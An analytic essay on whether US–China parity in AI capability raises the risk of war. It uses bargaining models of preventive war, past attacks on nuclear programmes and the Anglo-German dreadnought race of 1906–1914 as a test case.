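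If parity does encourage war, uncertainty may be the reason. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, combined a bargaining model with data on conflicts and concluded that states know least about each other's position when they are close to equal. A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength, and it secretly has 20 percent more strength than its rival believes. The hidden strength raises its chance from 50 to about 55 percent if the two appear equal, but only from 9 to about 11 percent if the rival appears ten times as strong.

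Balance-of-power theorists draw the opposite lesson from uncertainty. In their view, as Quinn and Wilkenfeld summarise it in *Power Play*, leaders who cannot tell who would win are more cautious. Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two governments agree that each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and that each would lose a tenth of the prize by fighting. Both will then prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40 percent of the prize. If each instead has private reasons to put its own chance at 65 percent, each will insist on at least 55 percent, and no division can satisfy both. Two governments with secret AI models could easily be in the second position, because each would know what its own system can do but have to guess at the other's.

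### What the studies can show about AI powers

None of these studies can give the odds of a war between the United States and China, because there are few similar cases and most come from before 1945. Only 20 of the 150 years Bremer studied came after the invention of nuclear weapons, and all the wars in Organski and Kugler's table began before it. By the usual count, the last war between great powers was the Korean War, in which Chinese and American troops fought each other from 1950 to 1953, more than a decade before China first tested a nuclear weapon.

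Powell's model is one way to think about how nuclear weapons affect the risk of war. If each side is certain that war would harm the other by more than the gap between the other's power and its share of the benefits, neither can threaten war credibly. In the example with equal power and an 80:20 settlement, the 21 percent risk would drop to zero if everyone knew that war would harm each side by at least 0.3. A full nuclear exchange would surely do more harm than that. Organski and Kugler doubted that nuclear arsenals made the difference people usually assume, but the decades of peace between nuclear-armed great powers since they wrote are some evidence against their view. The model is less reassuring about covert attacks on data centres, which might do the attacker very little harm.

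The measures of power are also crude. The usual one, the Composite Index of National Capability, averages a country's shares of the world's population, city dwellers, steel output, energy use, soldiers and military spending. It leaves out chips and software. By that index, China was well ahead of the United States by 2007, though few generals in either country would have agreed. National output is no clearer, since China's economy is about two thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates but larger when adjusted for prices. Williams's *The Balance of Power and War* describes a newer measure by Carroll and Kenkel, which estimates the chance that one state would beat another in a dispute. This is close to Powell's *p*, but the estimates come from past disputes, in which AI played no part.

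Sharing a border comes first in Bremer's ranking, so the Pacific Ocean should make war between China and the United States less likely than war between equally powerful neighbours. But an ocean does little to slow a cyberattack, so distance protects much better against invasion than against sabotage.

Evidence about wars also cannot show whether AI firms behave better or worse when their models are equally good.

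### Standing parity and overtaking

The most important comparison for AI in Organski and Kugler's table is between two groups of equally powerful pairs. Ten pairs were equal because one side was overtaking the other, and five of them fought, while none of the six pairs that were equal without an overtaking did. A study that records only the ratio of power on a given date puts all 16 pairs in the same category, which may be another reason the statistical results conflict.

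There are good reasons to expect long-standing equality to be more stable than equality reached as one state overtakes another. States that have long been equal have had time to match their shares of the benefits to their power, and neither expects to be much weaker in ten years. A state that is overtaking another still lives under terms set when it was weaker, which is the mismatch in Powell's model, and its rival can see its own position getting worse.

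Either condition could produce equal scores on an AI test. China's models have followed America's for years without passing them, which looks more like a steady, slightly unequal standing than like overtaking. If a Chinese model took first place next spring, this evidence suggests the situation would be more dangerous, even though the two countries might be closer in capability than they are now. But the overtakings in the table took decades and reflected the growth of whole economies, whereas the lead in AI could change hands twice within a few months. If the two governments expected the lead to keep changing, they would have little reason to treat any one change as a transfer of power. They would have a strong reason to do so if they believed the next change would be the last.

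## Windows of opportunity and preventive attack

A government that expects the next shift in power to be permanent has a reason to fight before it happens, but its rival has a reason to offer concessions to avoid a war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) concluded that under very broad conditions there is some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Anyone who predicts a preventive war over AI therefore has to explain what would stop the two governments from settling.

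The usual explanation for preventive attack is the commitment problem. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes a version in which both states know that the rising state's promise of restraint will be worthless once it dominates. A worked example shows how much the declining state might be willing to lose in a war rather than rely on such a promise.

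### A bargain with an expiry date

Suppose two governments, a leader and a follower in AI, share benefits worth 1 in each period. Each values next period's benefits at 0.9 times this period's, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. If they fight, the winner gets the whole stream and each side suffers damage worth *c*. The follower has an even chance of winning a war now. From next period on, when the leader's new AI system will be running, the follower's chance is 10 percent. Both governments know all of this.

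War now is worth 5 - *c* to the follower. To prevent it, the leader can hand over all of this period's benefits, which are worth 1. It can also promise a generous share of later benefits, but from next period it will be stronger and will set the terms, so it will concede only what the follower could get by fighting. That is 1 - *c*, or nothing if *c* is above 1. The best credible peaceful deal is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 1 - *c*) to the follower.

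| Cost of war, *c* | War now | Best believable deal | Follower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.45 | Attack |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Attack |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

The follower attacks if war costs it less than 4, which is 40 percent of the total at stake. If that cost, *c*, is 2 for each side, each expects to get 3 from war, although a permanent even split would give each 5. The leader would willingly sign a treaty guaranteeing that split today, and might well intend to keep it. But next period it could break the treaty and take everything, and the follower would have no good way to resist.

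*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the value of everything to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. Powell traces wars of preemption to the same mechanism. Fearon had compared preemption to a standoff between two gunslingers with no sheriff, where each prefers peace to a gunfight but neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back.

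### How much depends on the assumptions

In the example, the leader sets the terms from next period on. In Fearon's model of preventive war, as Powell presents it, the declining state, here the follower, makes the offers instead. The leader would have a 90 percent chance of winning a later war, so that war would be worth 9 - *c* to it. The follower could offer it that much and keep 1 + *c*. High costs would then favour peace in two ways, by making an attack now less attractive and by weakening the leader's threat of a later war. Peace would be worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (1 + *c*) to the follower, which would attack only if *c* were below about 1.6. If *c* is between 1.6 and 4, peace depends on whether the follower would still have any bargaining power once it was weak.

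The two sides' costs need not be equal. When the follower makes the offers, it attacks if its own cost plus 0.9 times the leader's cost is below 3.1. A leader's cost above about 3.4 would prevent an attack even if the follower's own cost were zero. If the follower had a nuclear arsenal that the leader's AI could not neutralise, the leader's cost would be far higher than that. The follower would then have much less reason to attack, because it would have much less to fear from falling behind.

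A given decline in the follower's chance of winning is also more dangerous over four months than over ten years. If the chance dropped only from 50 to 45 percent next period, the leader could always prevent a war by offering the follower some of this period's benefits, although it might have to give up nearly all of them. The leader could do the same at each further drop of five points, so the follower's chance could fall to 10 percent without a war. If the whole decline happens in a single period, the leader has only one period's benefits to offer as compensation.

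The example also treats the shift in power as given, although the leader decides whether to build the new system. If *c* is 2 and the follower is sure to attack, the leader gets 3 by building and 5 by holding back and sharing equally, so it should hold back, provided it knows that the follower is watching. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that when states choose whether to arm, the threat of a preventive war can stop them, and war breaks out because one side can't see what the other is building. The threat to sabotage AI projects relies on the same reasoning. But American and Chinese firms build powerful AI to make money, so their governments would lose more by holding back than by giving up a weapon. Also, nobody can say in advance which training run will produce the decisive system.

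Finally, the war in the example settles everything, whereas a raid on data centres would probably only delay the leader's system. Suppose the two sides split the benefits evenly until that system works, after which the follower gets nothing. A raid that delays the system by three periods is worth 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73), or about 1.2, to the follower. The follower should therefore accept losses of up to 1.2 from the raid, compared with 4 from a war that settled the matter. The raid itself might involve almost no losses, but it could escalate. If escalation would mean a loss of 50 for the follower, a 2 percent chance of it makes the expected loss 1 and the raid just worthwhile, while a 3 percent chance makes the raid a mistake, and no government can estimate such a risk to within a percentage point.

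### The temptation changes sides

A side has a motive for preventive attack when it expects its relative power to decline. While the leader's advantage is growing, the follower has this motive. If AI capability is approaching a ceiling, the leader has it instead, because its advantage will soon shrink.

The same arithmetic allows a rough comparison with the leader's incentives. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning a war now but expects the follower to catch up next period, after which they would split the benefits evenly. War now is worth 8 - *c* to the leader, and peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so it attacks if *c* is below 2.5. The follower in the original example has a higher threshold, 4, because it faces domination, while the leader faces only equality. But if the leader's chance of winning now is 95 percent, its threshold also rises to 4.

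If both governments make the same forecast, only one of them can expect to decline relative to the other. But their forecasts may differ. The follower might expect the leader's automated research to take off, while the leader expects spies to copy its best model within weeks. Each would then expect to decline, and both would have a motive to attack. This mutual pessimism is more plausible between near-peers than between a leader and a distant follower, because either near-peer could be ahead next year.

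### Do governments use their windows?

Stephen Van Evera argues in *Causes of War* (1999) that windows of opportunity make war more likely, and that leaders often see windows that aren't there. Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars typically begin when a dominant military power fears a deep and lasting decline. In his theory, a declining state needs clear superiority before it will attack if there are several great powers, because the others may join in against it, but if there are only two, it may attack even when it is merely equal to its rival. If AI leaves the United States and China as the only great powers, Copeland's theory implies that parity may not prevent war between them.

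Japan saw a narrow window of opportunity when it attacked Russia in 1904. According to Fearon, the Japanese chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to compromise. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not prove this to the Russians without giving away its plans. Fearon treats the case as a problem of hidden information, not of commitment. A government with a secret AI system could face the same difficulty, since a demonstration that convinced a rival might also show the rival which of its own weaknesses to repair.

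*Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (Lebow, 1984) found that states often don't. In 1905, for example, Germany did not attack Russia, which was exhausted by defeat and revolution, although German leaders went to war nine years later in worse conditions. Lebow's finding can be reconciled with Copeland's theory. A historian who starts from the great wars will find a fear of decline behind many of them, but that does not show how often such fears lead to war. Estimating that also requires counting the windows that states let pass, and nobody has a complete list of those. A window therefore seems to raise the risk of war, but not enough to make war likely.

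### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are cases where a state considered destroying a rival's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. They resemble the AI problem because the feared capability did not yet exist, the facilities were vulnerable, and the would-be attacker had a deadline.

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some American officers and public figures wanted to use them before the Soviet Union could build its own. President Truman's government was unwilling to start a war to preserve this monopoly. NSC-68, an American strategy paper of 1950, considered and rejected preventive war. It argued that a nuclear attack alone would not make Moscow surrender, that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

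In July 1963 the Kennedy administration's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and China tested its first bomb a month later. During Sino-Soviet border fighting in 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union didn't attack either.

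Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and suffered very little for it. But *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that the attack prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed before, although by a slower technical route. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria and kept quiet about it. Syria denied that there had been a reactor and did not retaliate.

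In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, air defences, commanders and scientists, and the United States then bombed three sites, including the enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire came after 12 days. Shortly before the war, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and after the bombing its inspectors could not verify where that uranium was. The attackers wrecked buildings and machines but could not be sure they had destroyed the most valuable material, which trucks could carry away. This problem would probably be worse in an attack on an AI project, because a finished model is far easier to move than uranium.

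*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to target a programme if they had recently fought its owner, if the owner was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policies diverged. This suggests that their decisions depended heavily on fear of what a particular rival would do with the bomb, as well as on the shift in power it would bring.

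The countries that Israel and the United States bombed had no nuclear weapons and no comparable way to hit back. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, which could have overrun Western Europe. It also did not attack China in 1964, which was much weaker but so large that an attack might have led to a long war. These few cases suggest that governments accept the risk of a preventive attack far more readily against weak opponents than strong ones. Near-peer powers are strong opponents by definition, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

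### Preventive attack over AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out a framework for judging when a state might attack in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four variables: the character of the expected shift in power, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. In the worked example, these correspond respectively to the fall in the follower's chance of winning, its chance of success now, the cost *c*, and the assumption that the leader will take whatever it can.

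After analysing three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The worked example doesn't explain this difference, because the follower is usually the more easily tempted side there. One plausible explanation is that a state with AGI knows the technology works and can use it in the attack, while a state without AGI has to risk war over a forecast. However, the United States let its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 end peacefully, which counts against their ranking. Both findings are also informed judgements, since scenarios can't establish a probability.

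#### How large a shift leaders expect

According to Burdette and Demelash, quoted by Clark, the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight.

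In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney expects a large shift in power. He thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. No coalition could then punish it for breaking an earlier treaty. Other countries would therefore have a strong self-interested case for going to war before that happened, even if they would happily live with a superintelligent neighbour they could trust. One reader, who had also looked into the question, replied that the chance was below 10 percent because reliably disarming a nuclear power is extremely hard.

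The two estimates give very different results in the worked example. Suppose the leader's new system might cause the collapse in the follower's chance of winning, and that otherwise the two stay equal and split the benefits. If the chance of collapse is 50 percent, peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 3.25 to the follower, which attacks only if its losses from war would be less than 1.75. If the chance is 10 percent, peace is worth more than 5, and the follower would not attack even if it would lose nothing in the war. Enough doubt that a rival's AI is decisive can therefore keep a government at peace, even if it isn't sure the AI is harmless.

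The same effect makes reassurance easier. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its rivals, concedes that adversaries would be hard to convince if they were very confident that America would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. If they are less sure, modest reassurance may be enough to keep them from attacking.

#### Whether an attack would work

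*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's country without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about the rival's progress is unlikely ever to be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The Iranian case supports the first claim, since two of the world's most capable air forces could not be certain of the result against a much weaker country with a handful of main sites. But an attacker might not need to destroy every target. If the leader trains its most advanced model in one or two enormous data centres, wrecking them might delay it by several months, which could be its whole lead.

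Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable places. Once complete, these would make an attack less effective and therefore less tempting. But construction takes years and could itself create a short window in which a rival is tempted to attack before it loses the chance. This is an argument for starting before tensions are high.

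#### What an attack would cost

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a state might find the consequences of a preventive attack acceptable. They criticise the argument that the United States should race to superintelligence, which assumes that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both premises for the sake of argument and apply them to China and Russia. A rational state that understood the military advantage would see the American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. They call such an attack preemptive, although its motive would be preventive. The premises used to justify racing therefore also imply that it could provoke a war, although racing was supposed to make war unnecessary.

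Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but this contradicts the second premise. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Finally, the rival might believe that it could win the race. This last exception matters most for near-peers because it offers a reason for peace that does not depend on retaliation. A follower four months behind may prefer to spend its money on research and hope to overtake the leader. The racing state then has no assurance of victory, and the peace lasts only while the follower still hopes to win. If the leader's progress suddenly accelerated, a follower that had been content to compete could want to attack within weeks.

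The argument is valid against people who hold both premises with confidence, and Katzke and Futerman don't claim to have shown that either is true. It is weaker as a forecast, because a rational state would also understand that attacking a nuclear power might be suicidal. They reply that the attacker might expect to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, since neither side would want a full nuclear exchange. That is possible, but the attacker would have to be confident that the strike was big enough to stop the project and small enough that the victim would not escalate. An attack on hundreds of sites would probably lead the victim to escalate, and a few acts of sabotage might not stop the project.

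Rendall and colleagues share some of these doubts. They find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they note that an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. They also expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if its rival's leading AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

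Their doubt about policymakers' beliefs is the least durable, because it depends on policymakers' ignorance, and Clark sees a dilemma in this. Explaining the possible power of AGI to governments may help them prepare, but it also gives them the belief that would make an attack seem rational. Keeping quiet is also dangerous, since leaders who think superintelligence is fiction will do little to keep it under control. If the systems keep improving, leaders are unlikely to stay ignorant even if no one explains this to them, because they can see what their own countries' AI does.

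#### How inevitable conflict seems

The follower in the worked example assumes that the leader will take everything it can, but real governments don't always do this. The United States was far stronger than Canada throughout the last century and did not conquer it, and Canada did not launch a preventive war. Fuhrmann and Kreps's results also suggest that relations between states matter, since past fighting and opposed policies made attacks on nuclear programmes more likely.

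Public talk about AI can make domination seem more likely than it is. Katzke and Futerman mention that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve robust military superiority. They think such statements give China and Russia a clear reason to worry about their security. Amodei doesn't set American policy, but a foreign government trying to guess what the United States would do with a decisive system has little better evidence.

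A war could also begin without anyone deciding to attack an AI project. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States might fight over it for reasons that predate AI. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to lead to war. A Chinese government that thought it was losing the race might worry less about interrupting the chip supply, because that would also hurt the country in the lead. Fear of the next AI system could then be the deciding factor in China's choice to go to war, even if the conflict looked like an ordinary territorial dispute from outside.

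## The dreadnought race as a test case

From December 1906 to October 1909, Britain had a new kind of battleship in service and Germany had none. Both governments knew that the gap would close, because German yards were already building similar ships. These 34 months are therefore a good case for checking whether a short lead tempts the leader to attack while it lasts.

### How a new ship cancelled an old lead

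Britain had the world's largest navy and aimed to keep it stronger than the next two navies combined. Germany had begun building a large battle fleet under its navy laws of 1898 and 1900 but was far behind. Then Britain built HMS *Dreadnought*. The ship carried ten 12-inch guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and could travel at over 21 knots. *Jane's Fighting Ships*, an annual reference book, rated it equal to two or three older battleships.

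The dreadnought gave Germany an opening because it cancelled Britain's considerable advantage in older ships, as the military history blog Weapons and Warfare points out. Suppose one navy has 40 old battleships and its rival has 20, a ratio of 2. Each then adds ten new ships, each worth three old ones. Their strengths are now 70 and 50, a ratio of 1.4. If the old ships are so outclassed that they count for nothing, the ratio is 1, and the smaller navy has caught up without building faster than its rival.

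Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, went ahead with *Dreadnought* anyway, in part to preempt the United States and Japan. Both were already working on similar ships, and British yards could build faster than anyone else's.

The History Learning Site lists the new dreadnought battleships for each year, apparently by launch date. The running totals and ratios are calculated from its figures.

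| Year | New British | New German | British total | German total | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 1907 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | – |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 1.1 |
| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 11 | 1.5 |
| 1912 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 13 | 1.5 |
| 1913 | 7 | 3 | 26 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 1914 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 17 | 1.7 |

By this count the two navies were almost level at the end of 1909. But the table leaves out battlecruisers, which were faster and more lightly armoured, and Britain had launched three in 1907. A launched ship also needed a year or more of fitting out before it could fight. Germany launched its first four dreadnoughts in 1908, but none entered service until *Nassau* in October 1909.

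### Tirpitz's danger zone

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, wanted two German capital ships for every three British ones, according to Bönker (2015), *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. The historian Holger Herwig, quoted by Weapons and Warfare, explains that Tirpitz expected Britain to be the attacker in any war and thought an attacker needed a third more ships than the defender. (Strictly, that margin implies a German fleet three quarters the size of the British one, not two thirds.) Tirpitz reasoned that Britain might still win, but would lose so many ships that it could no longer protect its empire from other naval powers. He expected Britain to avoid a fight and make concessions to Germany for fear of that outcome. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online adds that he also meant this "risk fleet" to attract allies.

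Tirpitz's plan had a weak point, which he called the danger zone. A very small German fleet would not worry Britain, and the finished fleet would be too dangerous to attack, but for years in between the fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain and too weak to survive a British attack. The follower's danger zone is the leader's window of opportunity. Tirpitz tried to get through the danger zone by building steadily and attracting as little notice as possible, and he assured Kaiser Wilhelm II that the navy law of 1908 looked small and harmless. But he was aiming for a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's, so his target grew whenever Britain expanded its own fleet. In 1909 he expected to leave the danger zone in about 1915.

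His theory also relied on Britain having other enemies at sea. Japan destroyed most of Russia's fleet in 1905, and Britain settled its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. After that, if Britain's navy had taken heavy losses in beating Germany, it would have had much less to fear from anyone else. The deterrent was therefore weakest in the years when only Britain had dreadnoughts in service.

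### The attack that Fisher talked about

In 1807, the British bombarded Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet so that France could not use it. A century later, many German officers and politicians expected the British to do the same at Kiel, the main German naval base on the Baltic. Jonathan Steinberg's article "The Copenhagen Complex" (1966) is named after this fear.

Fisher did much to encourage it. In late 1904 he reportedly proposed an attack on Kiel to King Edward VII, who told him he must be mad. Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for the navy, was appalled and told the prime minister that Fisher had meant it. But the Admiralty's records don't contain even a cursory study of such an attack. Fisher also told the story to a journalist he had only recently met, which makes more sense if he wanted Berlin to hear a threat than if he had a secret plan.

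Fisher later made a stronger claim in *Memories* (1919), saying that in March 1908 he had urged the king to "Copenhagen" the German fleet, when Britain had seven dreadnoughts "fit to fight" and Germany had none, and that his proposal was discarded. He dictated the book 11 years afterwards, and the number is wrong for that date. Britain had launched seven dreadnoughts by then, four battleships and three battlecruisers, but only *Dreadnought* was ready for service. Seven to none would have been about right in the summer of 1909. There is decent evidence that Fisher liked to talk about a preventive attack, but very little that any British government considered one.

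The Germans nevertheless took the talk seriously. In December 1904 Chancellor Bülow told the British ambassador that many Germans believed Britain intended to attack them. Wilhelm ordered his army and navy staffs to prepare, and they planned to seize part of neutral Denmark when war broke out, to keep the British out of the Baltic. British officials could hardly believe the fear was genuine. If Fisher's threats were meant to deter, they may have done so, but they also led the weaker side to plan a hasty move against a third country. That made a future crisis more dangerous even though Britain was not going to attack.

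Britain had two reasons not to attack the German fleet while it had the chance. First, Germany was not a weak country like Denmark in 1807. It had the strongest army in Europe, and sinking its fleet would have left that army free to march on France. Second, Britain could keep its lead much more cheaply by building more ships. The Admiralty estimated in 1908 that British yards could deliver a dreadnought two years after the order, while German yards actually needed 36 to 40 months. Britain could therefore wait a year after Germany ordered a ship, order one of its own and still have it ready first.

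### The scare of 1909

In the winter of 1908–09 the Admiralty concluded that it no longer had this spare year. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* uses the surviving papers to reconstruct how it reached that conclusion.

The British naval attaché in Berlin reported in October 1908 that Germany had already placed contracts for two battleships it was not due to order until the following April. Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms firm Vickers, went to the Schichau shipyard in Danzig to look. The yard refused to let him in, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. Krupp, which made the German navy's heavy guns, was expanding its works at Essen. In half a year it bought roughly as much nickel, an ingredient of armour, as all the main British arms firms used in a full year.

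Much of this was true. In March 1909 Tirpitz admitted to the German parliament that he had promised two contracts early, but said he did so to get a better price and still expected delivery 36 months after the official date. He also said Schichau had started early to avoid laying off workers. The Admiralty had taken some care over its sources, too. When the manager of another British arms firm sent in alarming news about Krupp, an official asked for confirmation from someone less prejudiced. Dawson's employer also stood to gain from naval orders, but the Admiralty seems to have trusted him because he had served in the navy.

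Officials drew the wrong conclusions from the evidence. They assumed that ships begun early would be finished early, and that because Germany's yards were excellent, they must also be fast. Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, thought Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year, while the Admiralty put Britain's own limit at six. The resulting forecasts of Germany's fleet in spring 1912, which include battlecruisers, compare as follows with the 18 ships Britain expected to have.

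| Estimate of German dreadnoughts, spring 1912 | Number | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 13 | 1.4 |
| With early building | 17 | 1.1 |
| Worst case | 21 | 0.9 |
| Actual number | 10 | 1.8 |

Seligmann traces the error to bottlenecks that British visitors were not shown, though attachés could see a new gun factory. The German naval office kept changing designs and had to correct avoidable mistakes, and inspections of important parts failed or came late. Nearly all the armour came from a single combine, which had no competitor and often delivered late.

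Seligmann argues convincingly that the Admiralty's leaders believed in the danger, though some historians have suspected them of inventing it to get more money. The minister in charge, Reginald McKenna, had built his reputation on cutting defence spending and risked his career by demanding more ships. Seligmann thinks officials probably assumed the worst out of prudence, since they had just caught Tirpitz doing what he had always denied.

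Britain ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. In 1909 the government agreed to four, plus four more if needed, and it eventually built all eight. The taxes it proposed to help pay for them led to a constitutional crisis. The panic came even though Germany had no dreadnoughts in service in March 1909. Fear of a German lead in 1912 then enlarged Britain's lead, as the launches from 1911 onwards show. The Sea Lords, the admirals on the navy's governing board, thought that Britain might soon lose control of the sea, and by 1900 imports supplied more than half of the country's calories. They threatened to resign unless they got more ships, but they did not ask for an attack.

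### Failed talks and a slower race

In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to explore a deal. Germany offered to accept British superiority at sea if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war in which Germany was not the aggressor. Britain already had that superiority, and its ministers saw little reason to make concessions for it, least of all a promise that would alarm France. Tirpitz could block any agreement that limited his fleet. Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, because neither side would accept terms that left it worse off. A commitment problem may have made agreement harder, but the failure can be explained without one.

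A few weeks later, Winston Churchill, who had taken charge of the navy in 1911, suggested a building pause. He expected Germany to start three capital ships in 1913 and Britain to start five in reply, and proposed that both countries skip the year. A pause would have saved both countries money, and because five to three was close to the ratio between the whole fleets, it would have changed their relative strength very little. But it also meant Germany agreeing to remain second. Wilhelm turned the idea down, and Bönker regards the later talk of "naval holidays" as pure propaganda.

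The race slowed without an agreement. Russia was rebuilding its army, and from 1912 Germany shifted money from ships to soldiers. Germany's army law of 1913 added well over 100,000 men to its peacetime force. According to Clemmesen, leading naval officers in Britain and Germany had considered an early war inevitable during the crises of 1911 and 1912. Tension between the two countries eased in the spring of 1913. At the outbreak of war, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26, according to Bönker. The ratio was about 1.7 to 1, and Tirpitz had wanted to reduce it to 1.5 to 1.

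### Which decline Germany feared in 1914

Britain won its naval race with Germany, and the two countries went to war anyway, as Phillip Karber stresses in his foreword to Skold's *The Race with No Finish Line* (2023). This does not show that the race caused the war.

In 1914, German leaders talked about their decline on land more than any other. Russia had adopted a large army expansion programme, due to finish in about 1917, and was building railways that would bring its troops to the German frontier sooner. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so faster Russian mobilisation threatened it. According to a later account by Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, the army chief Helmuth von Moltke told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight before Russia finished rearming. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, Moltke wanted war "the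 sooner the better", while Tirpitz asked for another 18 months because the navy was not ready. If the naval balance had decided the timing, Germany would have had good reason to keep waiting.

This evidence has problems. Jagow wrote after a lost war, when German officials had strong reasons to describe it as defensive. The historian Fritz Fischer put far more weight on German ambition than on fear. A government that dreads its rival's growth may also still hope the rival will back down in a crisis, as some German leaders hoped Russia would in July 1914. Fear of Russia explains why they were willing to risk a general war, but it is weaker evidence that they wanted one.

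The naval race was still partly to blame for the war. Bönker agrees that it did not cause the decision for war, but he argues that losing it contributed to a panic among German elites about Germany's place as a world power, and that this panic was a necessary condition for the brinkmanship of July 1914. The race also tied Britain more closely to France. In 1912 the French concentrated their battleships in the Mediterranean while the British gathered theirs in the North Sea, and on 2 August 1914 the British cabinet promised to protect the French coast from the German fleet. But Britain had settled with France in 1904, before *Dreadnought* existed, and Bönker notes that until well after 1906 British naval planners were still thinking about war with France and Russia. The race strengthened an alignment that had other origins, and so helped turn a war that began over the Balkans into one between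 Britain and Germany.

### From battleships to AI

Writers on AI draw comparisons with nuclear weapons more often than with dreadnoughts. Ferguson's *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026) likens the contest between the United States and China to Cold War brinkmanship. Bellin's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* (2023) applies the dreadnought race to the same two countries, but to their fleets rather than their AI. The dreadnought race is still useful for thinking about AI because it shows a leader losing much of an old advantage through its own invention.

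A new training method could have a similar effect. The United States has far more computing power than China, and a method that needed much less of it would reduce that advantage. The leader in AI would still keep more of what it had, because a data centre built to train one model can usually train its successor, whereas nobody could turn an old battleship into a dreadnought.

The 1909 scare applies better to AI. British officials had good information about slipways, gun factories and nickel, but they still overestimated the German fleet of 1912 by 70 percent or more. A government that counts a rival's chips and power stations could likewise overestimate the rival's models. It could also underestimate them, since a better algorithm leaves no stockpile to count.

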